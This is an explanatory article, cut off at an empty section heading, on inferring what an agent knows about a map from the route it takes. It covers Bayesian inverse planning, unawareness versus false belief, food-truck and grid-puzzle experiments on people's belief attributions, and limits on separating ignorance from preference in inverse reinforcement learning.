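# Inferring what an agent knows about its environment from the route it takes

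## What does it mean to infer an agent's knowledge from its route?

Inferring an agent's knowledge from its route means using the path it took through an environment to work out what it believed about that environment at the time. The agent may be a person, an animal, a robot or a figure in a simulation. The problem belongs to a family of problems in cognitive science and machine learning in which an observer infers mental states from behaviour. Most methods in that family infer what the agent tries to avoid. In *What do you know?*, Schultheis, Schönfeld and colleagues (2025) instead infer what the agent knows about the map.

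Detours that come from ignorance are common enough to measure. On 5 and 6 February 2014, a strike on the London Underground closed 171 of its 270 stations for at least part of the time, and many commuters had to find another way to work. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) used travel-card records to see what these commuters did after every station reopened. Some kept their new route. A World Economic Forum summary (2015) puts the effect at about five percentage points, relative to commuters whom the strike had not forced to explore. Because the old route was available again, Larcom and colleagues reason that those who gave it up had found a better one, which they could have taken before the strike. The schematic Tube map probably made the better route harder to find. The paper cites an earlier calculation that distances on the map and on the ground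 have a correlation of only 0.22. The strike also had a stronger effect in areas where the map is more distorted. An observer who had only the card records from before the strike could easily have mistaken these commuters' ignorance of a faster route for a preference for the slower one.

### The map, and the agent's version of it

A map can be written as a graph of junctions and the passages that join them, where each passage has a length. The agent starts at one junction and wants to reach another, its goal. The observer sees the agent's trajectory, which is the sequence of positions it passes through on the way. The agent also has a cost function, which assigns each step or route a cost based on the agent's preferences. In the simplest case the cost is the length, but for a person who hates stairs or dark streets, some short passages have a high cost.

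The smallest map on which the problem arises has two passages from start to goal, an alley of length 4 and a main road of length 7. The agent takes the main road. If only length matters, this route is 3 units worse than the alley.

Whether this was a mistake depends on the agent's knowledge state, which is what it believes about each part of the map at a given moment, together with what it is unsure or unaware of. The agent may know that the alley is open. It may know that the alley exists but be unsure whether the gate is locked at night. It may be wrongly certain that the alley is a dead end. Or it may be unaware that the alley exists.

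Economists and logicians have studied the last of these cases. *Unawareness* (Schipper, 2014) describes it as a lack of conception rather than of information. An agent that is unsure about the gate lacks information and can ask a passer-by or walk over and look, but an agent that is unaware of the gate doesn't know there is anything to ask about. Modica and Rustichini (1999) define an agent as aware of something if it knows it or knows that it does not know it.

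The definition separates doubt from unawareness, but it misclassifies an agent that holds a false belief. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) gives the example of an investor who is sure that a firm is profitable when it is losing money and hiding the losses through fraud. The investor does not know that the firm is profitable, because it isn't, and does not know that he does not know, because he thinks he does. The definition therefore counts him as unaware of the firm's profitability, even though he may be thinking about it. A walker who is wrongly sure that the alley is blocked is in the same position, so false belief needs its own category.

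An agent's map can also include obstacles that don't exist. In an example from *Probabilistic programs for inferring the goals of autonomous agents* (2017), an agent crosses a square area with a dividing wall, which it can pass above or below. The agent wrongly believes there is another wall and plans its path around it. It stops in the upper left corner, which establishes its goal, and the shape of its path is then evidence of the position, length, and angle it believes the imagined wall has.

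There is also a formal reason to distinguish unawareness from doubt. The standard model of knowledge uses one list of possible states of the world, and the agent knows at least whatever holds in all of them. Schipper presents a short proof, from Dekel and colleagues, that such a model cannot represent unawareness. Suppose an agent is unaware of the alley. It should then also be unaware of being unaware of it, so it cannot know that it lacks knowledge of its own unawareness. But no agent ever knows that it is unaware of a particular alley. The agent therefore lacks this knowledge in every state on the list, so the model implies that it knows it lacks it, which is a contradiction. Heifetz and colleagues avoid the problem by using several lists, some more detailed than others, and letting the unaware agent reason with a less detailed one. On a map, the observer has a graph with both passages,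 and the unaware agent plans on a graph that contains only the main road.

### Planning forwards, then backwards

Inverse planning is the method for inferring an agent's knowledge state from its route. The framework comes from *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) and has three steps.

The observer begins with a forward model, a model that predicts an agent's movements from its goal, its costs and its knowledge. One could assume that the agent always takes the cheapest route on its own map. A single trip by the main road would then prove that the agent did not know of an open alley, which is too strict, because people get distracted and misjudge distances. Baker and colleagues use softmax choice instead. Applied to whole routes, the rule is:

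P(route) = exp(−β × cost of route) / sum of exp(−β × cost) over all routes on the agent's own map

The agent is more likely to take a shorter route but never certain to, and the parameter β sets how strongly it favors shorter routes. At β = 0 it ignores length, and as β grows it almost always takes the shortest route. The value of β can only be interpreted relative to the units of length, because doubling every length on the map has the same effect as doubling β.

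With β = 1, an agent that knows the open alley takes the main road with probability

e⁻⁷ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁷) = 1 / (1 + e³) = 1 / 21.09 = 0.047.

An unaware agent's map has only one route, so the sum in the denominator has only one term. The probability is e⁻⁷ / e⁻⁷ = 1.

These two numbers are likelihoods, which are the probabilities of the observed data under each hypothesis. The agent took the main road, and this observation is about 21 times as probable under the hypothesis "unaware" as under "knows the alley". The probability that the agent is unaware also depends on how plausible each hypothesis was before the observation.

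Bayes' rule supplies this. It multiplies each likelihood by the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the data, and rescales the products so that they add up to 1. The result is the posterior. From equal priors of 0.5,

P(unaware | main road) = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0.047 × 0.5) = 0.5 / 0.5237 = 0.955.

The figure moves a good deal with the assumptions. If nine in ten people in the neighbourhood know the alley, the prior for "unaware" is 0.1 and the posterior falls to 0.70. If ninety-nine in a hundred know it, the posterior is 0.18, and the better guess is that someone who knew the alley had an off day. The value of β matters as well (priors equal again):

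| β | P(main road), if the agent knows the alley | Posterior for "unaware" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| 0.5 | 0.182 | 0.846 |
| 1 | 0.047 | 0.955 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.998 |

Even at β = 0, where the agent ignores cost, the posterior probability that it is unaware of the alley is above one half, because an unaware agent can only take the main road. A single trip by the alley would have shown that the agent knew about it, whatever the prior, because the likelihood of "unaware" would have been zero. A trip by the main road can make that knowledge improbable but can't rule it out.

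The list of hypotheses is a bigger problem than either number. Suppose the observer adds a third candidate, an agent that wrongly believes the alley is closed. This agent also takes the main road with probability 1. With equal priors of one third each, the posterior is 0.488 for "unaware", 0.488 for "wrong" and 0.023 for "knows". The trip is strong evidence against "knows" but doesn't distinguish between the other two. For an agent that is unsure about the gate, the likelihood depends on how much the doubt deters it, so the observer needs a theory of planning under doubt before calculating the posterior. An agent that knows about the alley but dislikes it would also take the main road.

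### What the cause of a detour changes

The reason the agent took the main road matters for predicting its next trip, though not for describing this one. An agent that knows the alley and took the main road by chance will use the alley next time with probability 0.953. An unaware agent will take the main road again unless it discovers the alley first. To predict the next trip, the observer averages the two hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities, which gives the main road a probability of 0.955 × 1 + 0.045 × 0.047 ≈ 0.957.

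Suppose the council puts up a sign to the alley at the start of both routes. The unaware agent now knows about the alley, and its probability of taking the main road drops from 1 to 0.047. Someone who believes the alley is closed would instead need a sign saying it is open. For someone who finds the alley unpleasant, the council could improve the lighting or do nothing.

### A framework built for goals

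Baker and colleagues first tested inverse planning on a different unknown. Their agents move through a grid, where a straight step costs 1 and a diagonal step √2, and the observer wants to know where they are heading. Bayes' rule takes the form

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". There is no term for knowledge. Baker and colleagues assume that the agent sees the whole environment, so that its beliefs simply equal the facts.

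In their first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move across a grid of 17 by 9 squares with three marked goals, A, B and C. A wall stood in the way, and in some trials it had a gap. When the animation paused, the participants rated how likely each goal was. They rated B less likely when the dot went round a wall with a gap than when it went round a solid wall, because a dot heading for B would have saved distance by using the gap. As in the alley example, a shortcut not taken counts as evidence, but only if the agent knows about the shortcut. The instructions described the dots as intelligent aliens that could pass through gaps, and the model's hypotheses did not include an alien that had not noticed a gap.

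The best model, which allowed the goal to change along the way, had a correlation of 0.97 with the participants' ratings, compared with 0.82 for a model with one fixed goal. This is somewhat weaker evidence for the framework than it appears, because a crude rule based only on the dot's latest move reached 0.96. The rule did clearly worse only on trials where the earlier part of the path mattered. In the second experiment, where people judged after the fact what the dot had been heading for at an earlier point, the gap was a little wider, with 0.95 for the best model and 0.91 for the rule.

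The third experiment is the most relevant to detours. Its 23 participants saw one or more complete paths and then predicted how the same agent would travel from a new starting point. They inferred that the agent was making a deliberate stop on the way when the detour was long, and they inferred this more firmly when paths from different starting points passed through the same spot. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with those of a model that included such stops, and −0.03 with those of the model with one fixed goal.

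In the first experiment, the fixed-goal model fitted the ratings best at β = 0.5, while the changing-goal model fitted them best at β = 2. The fixed-goal model could explain a detour only as noise, so it needed a noisier agent, meaning a lower β. A model that can't represent an agent's ignorance would presumably make a similar mistake and treat people who have never heard of the alley as careless.

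All these correlations compare the model with onlookers' judgments. The experimenters drew the paths themselves, so there was no real traveller whose knowledge could be checked against those judgments. Testing whether inverse planning recovers what a traveller really knows requires travellers whose knowledge the experimenter controls. Yang (2021), in a conference poster, applied softmax choice and Bayes' rule to the trajectories of Minecraft players in two conditions, "signal" and "no signal", which differed in what the players knew. The method identified the condition correctly for 13 of the 18 players with the signal and 22 of the 36 without it. This is slightly better than a coin toss in both groups, but the method was right about 35 of the 54 players overall, and always answering "no signal" would have been right about 36.

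Baker and colleagues recognized the restriction in their model and identified a way to remove it: the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of acting when the state of the world is only partly seen. Inverting a POMDP would let an observer infer beliefs and goals together. They left this for later work because optimal planning in a POMDP is computationally intractable, so any usable version would have to approximate it.

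## How well do Bayesian models match the beliefs that people read into movement?

On small maps, Bayesian models closely match the beliefs that people attribute to a moving agent. When people watch an agent move and rate what it believes, a good model's predictions usually correlate with the average rating at between 0.75 and 0.9. These correlations measure agreement with the people watching, who may be wrong about the agent.

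In 2009, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum left inverting a POMDP for later work. They did it for a small grid world in *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2011). Theory of mind is psychologists' name for the capacity to explain what others do by what they want and believe. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) then gave the model its fullest test.

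### The student and the food trucks

The agent in the model is a hungry student who leaves his office to find lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the campus, but it has only two parking spots, so at least one truck is always missing. The student can see the near spot from his office, but a building hides the far one. He knows the campus layout and his own position. He can be unsure only about which truck, if any, is parked in a spot he can't see.

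For each square of the grid, the model computes what the student can see from there as an isovist, the region within an unobstructed line of sight in any direction. If a parking spot lies inside that region, the student sees what is in it. The 2011 version also lets him occasionally overlook things, and a probability of 0.1 for this gave the best fit.

His belief is a probability for each possible arrangement of the trucks. Bayes' rule updates it at every step:

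b_t(y) ∝ P(o_t | x_t, y) × b_{t−1}(y)

Here y is an arrangement, x_t is his position at time t, o_t is what he sees from there, and b_t(y) is the probability he gives to y at that time. Suppose he starts out believing that the far spot holds the Mexican truck with probability 0.6, the Lebanese truck with probability 0.2 and nothing with probability 0.2. While the building hides the spot, he would see the same thing under all three arrangements, so his probabilities don't change. When he rounds the corner and sees the Lebanese truck, the probabilities of the other two arrangements drop to zero (ignoring oversights).

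Each truck gives him a reward, and each step subtracts 1 from his total. He plans for the highest expected total, so he may walk to look at the far spot if what he might find there is worth the steps. He then chooses his moves by softmax, as in the alley example, but with expected reward in place of cost.

### Reading one path

The observer has four unknowns to relate to the student's action A: his beliefs B, his desires D, his percept P (what he saw) and, in some cases, the situation S itself. For a single action, with B₀ as the belief before he looks and B₁ as the belief after, Bayes' rule gives

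Pr(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) × Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B₀, D, S).

The last factor is the prior. The other three are the planning, updating and seeing parts of the forward model. For a whole path, the calculation repeats at every step, and each step's belief becomes the starting point for the next.

In one scenario, the Korean truck is in the near spot, the Lebanese truck is in the far spot, and the Mexican truck is absent. The student comes out, sees the Korean truck and walks past it. A student who liked Korean food best would have stopped there, so combinations of belief and desire in which Korean comes first lose most of their probability. The remaining combinations are those in which he prefers one of the other trucks and thought it likely enough to be behind the building. He rounds the corner, sees the Lebanese truck, pauses, and goes back to the Korean one, so the combinations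 in which Lebanese comes first lose their probability too. The best remaining explanation is that he likes Mexican food most, then Korean, then Lebanese, and that he set out with the false belief that the Mexican truck was behind the building. The 16 people who watched this path came to the same conclusion about the Mexican truck.

How strong was his belief? That depends on how much he wanted the Mexican truck. Suppose the Korean truck is 5 steps from the office and the corner is 10. From the corner, the far spot is another 5 steps, and the way back to the Korean truck is 10. If p is his probability that the Mexican truck is there, and he prefers it to the Korean truck by an amount d, the look is worth the walk when

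p × (d + 5) > 15.

If d = 25, he must think the truck is more likely to be there than not, but if d = 55, a probability just above one quarter is enough. The path alone is consistent with either a mild preference and a confident belief or a strong preference and a much less confident belief, so the model infers a joint distribution over preferences and beliefs. A longer detour requires a stronger preference or a more confident belief, and Baker and colleagues found in 2011 that people's ratings shifted with the length of the walk as the model predicted.

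### Two experiments

In the first experiment, Baker and colleagues varied which trucks were present, the shape of the buildings, the starting point and the path across scenarios. Participants watched each animation with the student's field of view marked, then rated on seven-point scales how much he liked each truck and what he had believed about the far spot before setting out. The 2017 analysis covered 73 scenarios and 16 participants. The 2011 paper apparently uses the same data, since both papers describe 17 recruits, one of whom misunderstood the instructions, and 78 scenarios before exclusions. The two papers are therefore better counted as one test than as two.

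The second experiment had 176 participants, recruited online, and 19 scenarios. An agent looks for lunch in a building with one food cart in each of its three halls (north, west and east). Everyone knows that he prefers the Afghan cart to the Burmese, and the Burmese to the Colombian. The Afghan and Burmese carts may be closed. The participants can't see the carts and must work out from the agent's path which cart is where.

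In one scenario he looks into the north hall, then the west hall, and returns to the north to eat. If the north hall had held an open Afghan cart, he would have stayed there. If the west hall had held one, he would have eaten there, and if it had held a different cart, he would have gone on to the east to look for the Afghan one. So the Afghan cart is in the west and closed, and he has settled for the Burmese cart in the north. Most participants gave this answer, as did the model, which chooses among 24 possible worlds (six arrangements of the carts, times four combinations of open and closed).

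Baker and colleagues compared the full model with three simpler ones. TrueBelief assumes that the agent already knows where everything is. NoCost assumes that walking is free. MotionHeuristic has no mental states at all, and maps features of the movement, such as motion towards a truck, directly onto the ratings. To keep models with many adjustable numbers from gaining an unfair advantage, they fitted each model on some scenarios and tested it on others, over 100,000 random splits. The median correlations with people's average ratings were:

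| Model | Desires (experiment 1) | Initial beliefs (experiment 1) | Cart locations (experiment 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| TrueBelief | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| NoCost | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| MotionHeuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The failure of NoCost shows why the effort of walking matters when inferring beliefs from a route. If walking took no effort, the student could make a long trip to the far spot without a confident belief about what was there, so the path would be much weaker evidence of what the student expected to find. Belief updating also matters. In the 2011 paper, a model in which the student never revises an initial belief had a correlation of only 0.39 with the belief ratings.

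The results for beliefs favor the full model less than those in the other two columns. A simple motion heuristic did about as well, scoring 0.77 against the model's 0.78. Baker and colleagues reply that the heuristic's predictions fall mostly into two clusters, with little variation within either, and that it predicts desires poorly. Both points are fair, but this experiment alone gives little reason to use a POMDP to infer only beliefs. The second experiment supports the full model better, because the heuristic fell well short of it even with 48 fitted weights.

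The 0.91 correlation for desires comes almost wholly from differences between seven types of scenario, such as "goes straight to the near truck" and "checks the far spot and comes back". People's ratings of desire hardly varied within a type, and once Baker and colleagues controlled for type, the model's predictions for the 73 individual scenarios had a correlation of only 0.07 with those ratings. Ratings of belief varied more with the details of the walls and distances, and the model captured some of this variation, with a partial correlation of 0.28.

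Beliefs are harder to match than desires because, as Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum point out, a hand reaching for a glass shows what a person wants, but no movement shows as directly what she thinks is in the glass.

In the second experiment, the model without beliefs needed a noisier agent (a lower β), as expected. TrueBelief fitted best at β = 0.25, and the full model at 1.5. In the first experiment, TrueBelief had the higher value, at 9.0 against 2.5 for the full model. These values of β are the ones that best reproduce the ratings, so they are poor evidence of how carefully any agent plans.

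### How much someone knows

The student's possible beliefs about the far spot can be listed in one line. On a real map, an observer often can't list everything a person might believe, but may still have an opinion about how much the person knows. For example, a stranger who leaves a railway station and walks past the large street map without looking at it probably knows the area, though an observer couldn't say which streets she knows.

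In *I can tell you know a lot, although I'm not sure what*, Aboody, Davis and colleagues (2021) asked people to rate how much an agent knew from the actions it chose. They designed the task so that the actions always fitted several states of knowledge. Their model of these judgments assumes that agents maximize epistemic utility, meaning roughly that they act to learn what is worth learning to them. The model reproduced the finer pattern of the ratings, so people's judgments of how much an agent knows seem to be graded and to follow the evidence.

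An observer can know how many passages an agent knows without knowing which ones. Suppose a map has ten passages and the observer is sure that the agent knows exactly eight. There are 45 possible sets of eight, and the observer may have no idea which is right. The posterior then gives each of those sets the same probability and every other set zero. The prior needs care, however, because one that is uniform over sets of known passages is not uniform over the number known. Of the 1,024 possible sets, 252 contain exactly five passages and only one contains all ten, so this prior makes knowing five passages 252 times as likely as knowing all ten.

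A person's search for information is good evidence of how much they don't know, if the observer accounts for how hard the information is to get. Aboody and Jara-Ettinger (2020), in *From information-seeking actions (and their costs)*, showed 40 adults an explorer who decides whether to collect a map before searching an island for treasure. Participants made two judgments at once, about how much the explorer knew about the treasure's location and how much information the explorer thought the map contained. A model in which explorers weigh information against the difficulty of getting it correlated with their judgments at 0.86 (95% interval 0.74 to 0.93). A longer preprint on the same theme, *People can infer the magnitude of other people's knowledge*, includes the rating task on amounts and a second experiment that also asks for both judgments at once.

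A small calculation with softmax choice, separate from the model in the study, illustrates why the price matters. The treasure is in one of six places, and each dig costs 1. An explorer who knows the place digs once. One with no idea digs 3.5 times on average, so an accurate map would save her 2.5 digs. With β = 1 and equal priors, her decision gives these odds:

| Cost of fetching the map | If she fetches it, odds that she has no idea | If she leaves it, odds that she knows |
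|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 to 1 | 6.6 to 1 |
| 1 | 3.0 to 1 | 4.0 to 1 |
| 6 | 11.9 to 1 | 1.03 to 1 |

If the map takes no effort to get, picking it up is only weak evidence that an explorer doesn't know the place, since even one who does may as well check it. If the map takes a lot of effort to get, leaving it behind is almost no evidence that she knows the place, because it isn't worth the trouble to anyone. An explorer who thinks the map is blank expects it to save her no digs, so she behaves just like one who already knows the place. The observer therefore has to judge what she knows about the place together with what she believes about the map.

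### Putting the belief into words

Most people express their views about what others know in sentences rather than on a seven-point scale. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, built a model that scores such sentences against an agent's moves. The agent is a player in a grid puzzle called Doors, Keys & Gems who wants one of four gems, some of them behind locked doors. Each door needs a key of the same colour, and some keys are hidden in boxes. The player can see everything in the maze except what is inside the boxes.

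Ying and colleagues first had 42 people watch the player and write sentences about its beliefs at the start and at the moment the animation stopped. After removing unsuitable answers, they had 241 sentences about current beliefs and 228 about initial beliefs. They used some of these, along with implausible sentences from other scenarios, in a rating task over 20 scenarios. In this task, 94 people rated sentences about current beliefs, and another 104 rated sentences about initial beliefs.

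The model uses a language model to translate each sentence into a logical formula about probabilities. "The player believes that box 2 is empty" is translated to mean that the player assigns a probability of at least 0.75 to box 2 being empty. The threshold is 0.20 for "might" and 0.95 for "must". The model uses inverse planning to infer the player's goal and beliefs from its moves. A sentence's score depends on how much better the moves fit if the sentence is true than if it is false.

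In one scenario, the player begins by walking away from box 3. Raters and the model both lean towards "The player believes that box 3 is empty", because a player who expected a useful key there would have gone to look. When the player opens box 2, finds nothing, and turns back towards box 3, support for that statement falls. Support for "The player initially believed that box 3 was empty" falls less, because the player may have been sure of this at the start, or may only have thought box 2 was the better one to try first.

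Over all the sentences, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the average ratings, which rose to 0.81 with hand-checked translations. A version that assumed the player already knew what was in the boxes reached only 0.10. A version that assumed the player could not plan for subgoals, such as fetching a key, reached 0.58 for current beliefs and 0.07 for initial ones. This gap makes sense because an observer can often infer a current belief from what the player has just seen, but can infer an initial belief only from the choice of route, which requires a theory of how the player plans. Ying and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose best correlations were 0.52 and 0.23. Both models date from 2024, so these results don't show what current models can do.

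The model did poorly on sentences with "know". It treats knowledge as true belief, and for sentences about what the player initially knew, its correlation with raters' judgments was 0.31. In one scenario, the player walks confidently past two boxes to a third. The model infers that the player may well know where the red key is. Raters mostly said that the player did not know, apparently because it had not yet looked inside. In everyday speech, a confident and correct guess isn't knowledge. A method that infers an agent's knowledge from its route recovers what the agent believes, so its results will sometimes sound wrong to people who use "knows" in the ordinary sense.

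The model's prior also affects how well it matches people's ratings. If the model starts with every initial state and belief equally likely, a vague sentence such as "a red key might be in box 1, 2 or 3" gets a high score before the player has moved, because it is true in so many cases. People seem to start near the middle of the scale instead and move when there is evidence. Starting each sentence at fifty-fifty raised the model's correlation with people's ratings from 0.71 to 0.80 for initial beliefs and made almost no difference for current ones.

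### Agreeing with observers and being right

Suppose the student walked past the Korean truck because he was distracted by his phone, then noticed and went back. Everyone who watches concludes that he was hoping for Mexican food, and the model's inference matches theirs. The correlation between the model and people's judgments is excellent, even though both are wrong about the student.

Baker and colleagues think that people may plan nearly optimally when they walk towards food over short distances, in which case observers who assume good planning would often be right. But they also allow that observers may carry this assumption into settings where people plan badly. The model would then still describe the observers well, but not the agents. The two food-truck experiments cannot distinguish these cases, because the experimenters composed these paths too.

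Disagreement between a model and human raters doesn't always mean that the model is wrong, either. In one of the 2025 puzzles, the player's moves implied that it had thought a red key was most likely to be in box 1, so the model gave a score of zero to a sentence that named box 2. Raters scored the sentence low at first and then higher, which Ying and colleagues attribute to the several steps of reasoning needed to reach the right answer. The mismatch lowers the model's correlation with the raters, even though the raters made the mistake in this case.

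Raters lose nothing if their ratings are wrong, so one improvement is to use a task in which people's inferences affect how well they do. In *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026), people played a game on a 12-by-11 grid. The player must reach a treasure chest, which may be behind a coloured barrier, and only one of several wizards has the amulet that opens it. Other characters on the grid usually know which wizard has the amulet. At each step, the player either moves or stays put and watches one of these characters take a step. The model compares the expected outcome of searching now with that of watching first. To estimate the second, it has to infer what the watched character wants and believes.

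In each of four experiments, the model's predictions of how long people would watch had a correlation of 0.90 to 0.95 with how long they did. A version that inferred mental states but ignored the downside of watching reached only 0.06 in the first experiment, because it predicted that people would keep watching on maps where the wizards were close by, when in fact they went to look. The experiments measured decisions, and participants who misread a character wasted steps. The results show how people use their beliefs about someone else's mind, but the correlations don't depend on whether those beliefs are accurate.

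Another limit of the models is that the student can be wrong about the trucks but not about the layout of the campus. Before the main analysis, Baker and colleagues set aside five scenarios in which he walks round the left side of a building although the right side is shorter. They counted this path as irrational because no belief about the trucks or taste in food explains it. Yet a student who had never noticed the way round on the right would take it. These paths are the interesting ones for an observer who wants to know what a traveller knows of the map. The 2011 analysis included such paths, and they produced most of the model's largest errors.

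Adding beliefs about passages would quickly increase the number of hypotheses, though the change is simple in principle. In 2025, Ying and colleagues limited the number by representing a player's belief as three equal shares of probability, spread over the possible contents of the boxes. With three possibilities, there are 10 such beliefs, which multiplied by three true states and four goals makes 120 hypotheses. With nine possibilities, their largest case, there are 5,940 hypotheses, and the program needed up to 20 seconds for each of the player's moves. A map with only seven passages, each open or closed, has 128 possible states. By the same formula, even a hundred possibilities would give more than 68 million hypotheses.

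The planning is also hard to compute, and Baker and colleagues used approximate solvers even for their campus. Ying and colleagues simplified it by averaging the shortest-path costs that the player would face if it knew what was in the boxes. One aim of *What do you know?* is to move beyond such low-dimensional tasks.

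## Can ignorance be told apart from unusual preferences?

One trip rarely shows whether an agent doesn't know about a shorter route or dislikes it, because both can lead to the same detour. An observer can often tell which by watching what the agent does once it learns of the shorter route, or by watching it travel to several destinations. Both methods rely on assumptions about the agent that its behaviour can't confirm.

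Suppose an agent on the alley map knows the alley but dislikes it, and the dislike adds 4 to the alley's cost. The alley now costs this agent 8 and the main road still costs 7, so with β = 1 it takes the main road with probability

e⁻⁷ / (e⁻⁸ + e⁻⁷) = 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) = 0.731.

An unaware agent took the main road with probability 1, and an agent that knew about the alley and didn't mind it did so with probability 0.047. With equal priors, one trip by the main road makes it unlikely that the agent knows about the alley and doesn't mind it, but makes ignorance only slightly more likely than dislike.

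Now suppose someone shows the agent the alley before its next trip. If it was unaware, it now uses the alley with probability 0.953. If it dislikes the alley, it does so with probability 0.269. The posterior therefore depends on which way it goes:

| Hypothesis about the agent at the start | After one trip by the main road | If it then uses the alley | If it takes the main road again |
|---|---|---|---|
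| Unaware of the alley | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Knows the alley, dislikes it | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.91 |
| Knows the alley, no dislike | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.004 |

Watching more trips without showing the agent anything can help distinguish ignorance from a mild dislike of the alley, but not from a strong one. An agent with a dislike of 4 takes the main road ten times in a row with a probability of only 0.04, so ten such trips would point clearly to ignorance. With a dislike of 10, the probability is 0.99, and the agent looks just like one that has never heard of the alley. A strong enough dislike fits any number of such trips. Showing the agent the alley works best when the dislike is this strong, because an agent with a dislike of 10 would then use the alley less than once in a thousand trips.

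The table also leaves out an agent that is unaware of the alley and would dislike it. If the observer adds this fourth hypothesis and gives all four equal priors, the probability that the agent was unaware of the alley is 0.72 after the first trip. It rises to 0.83 if the agent uses the alley after seeing it. If the agent takes the main road again, the observer can be 96% sure that it dislikes the alley, but the probability that it had been unaware is 0.59. This is close to the prior of 0.5 because an agent that dislikes the alley would avoid it whether or not it knew about it.

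### Why behaviour alone can't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this problem. They divide an agent into a reward function and a planner. The reward function measures how much the agent values each action in each situation, so it is a cost function with the sign reversed. The planner turns the reward function into a policy, a rule for what the agent does in every situation. It contains all of the agent's biases and errors, including false beliefs. On the alley map, a dislike would belong to the reward function and ignorance to the planner.

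The theorem states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and output the policy. Three explanations therefore perfectly predict the behaviour of an agent that always takes the main road. It might have no preferences and a planner that always picks the main road. It might have a reward function that gives 1 for doing exactly what it does, and a planner that maximises immediate reward. Or it might hate everything it does and have a planner that always picks the worst option.

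More data would not help, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never come up. Preferring the simplest explanation would probably favor the strange explanations over a realistic one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and reward function together. Any such program must contain enough information to produce the policy, and the three strange explanations contain little else. A realistic explanation must also specify, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue only informally that realistic explanations are more complex, and they label the claim a conjecture. Simplicity also can't separate an agent that competently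 pursues what it wants from one that wants the opposite and always fails, because reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function adds almost nothing to the program.

Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example is closer to the alley, because each explanation pairs a different belief with a different desire. Alice holds a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he has the two remaining tens. That is improbable, but he has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. The call is rational in both cases. They note that in practice one could watch Alice play when she knew Bob's hand, which is the same test as showing the agent the alley. They add that this test too relies on assumptions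 about how people's choices relate to their wants.

People often agree when they judge each other's motives, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. This seems right. The theorem rules out inference only by an observer who will consider any planner. The observer in the alley example considers only softmax planners that plan on their own map, which excludes the agent that hates everything it does but not the agent that dislikes the alley.

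### What is left when the planner is known

In machine learning, inferring a reward function from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Even with a known planner, the inferred function can fit the behaviour and still be wrong. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula that always fits, which sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it. If an agent takes the main road on 95 trips in 100, the formula assigns the main road a reward of −0.05 and the alley a reward of −3.0, and softmax choice with β = 1 reproduces the 95% exactly. An unaware agent never takes the alley, so the formula gives the alley a reward of minus infinity, and a method that infers only rewards would represent the agent's ignorance as unlimited dislike.

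A milder ambiguity is that behaviour fixes rewards only up to a "potential", a value attached to each state, according to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026). Adding a potential is like charging the agent a toll of 2 to enter a junction and refunding it when the agent leaves. The toll and refund cancel on every route through the junction, so they don't affect the agent's choices and no amount of data can reveal them. This is harmless while the map stays the same. But if the council opens a new passage out of the junction, the observer has to guess whether the refund applies there too. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* warns that rewards that fit equally well can predict different behaviour in a new environment.

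Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a model that gives each competing explanation a probability. Their agent walks through a small grid of streets to find a place to eat. In one episode it takes a long route to a vegetarian cafe instead of the direct route, which passes a doughnut shop. It may be avoiding temptation, or it may have chosen badly by chance. It may also have set out for a noodle shop on the long route, not knowing it was closed, and settled for the cafe.

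The model infers preferences and beliefs jointly, so its estimates of how much the agent likes noodles and whether the agent thought the noodle shop was open depend on each other. If the agent was confident that the shop was open, the route is most plausible when the agent likes noodles a lot. If the agent thought the shop was closed, the route is no evidence about its taste for noodles, since it would not have gone there anyway. Evans and colleagues also asked people to explain the agent's behaviour, and the model captured the range of explanations they gave. As with the food trucks, this shows only that the model agrees with human observers.

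An observer who can't choose between explanations may still be able to predict what the agent will do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) applies this idea to an agent's model of the world, which behaviour also determines only in part, and examines which actions remain possible given everything the observer can't rule out. On the alley map, the unaware agent and the one with a dislike of 4 will both probably take the main road again, so the observer can predict the next trip without knowing which agent it is. If the council puts up a sign to the alley, their routes may differ, because the unaware agent could then learn about it.

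### Assumptions that separate knowledge from cost

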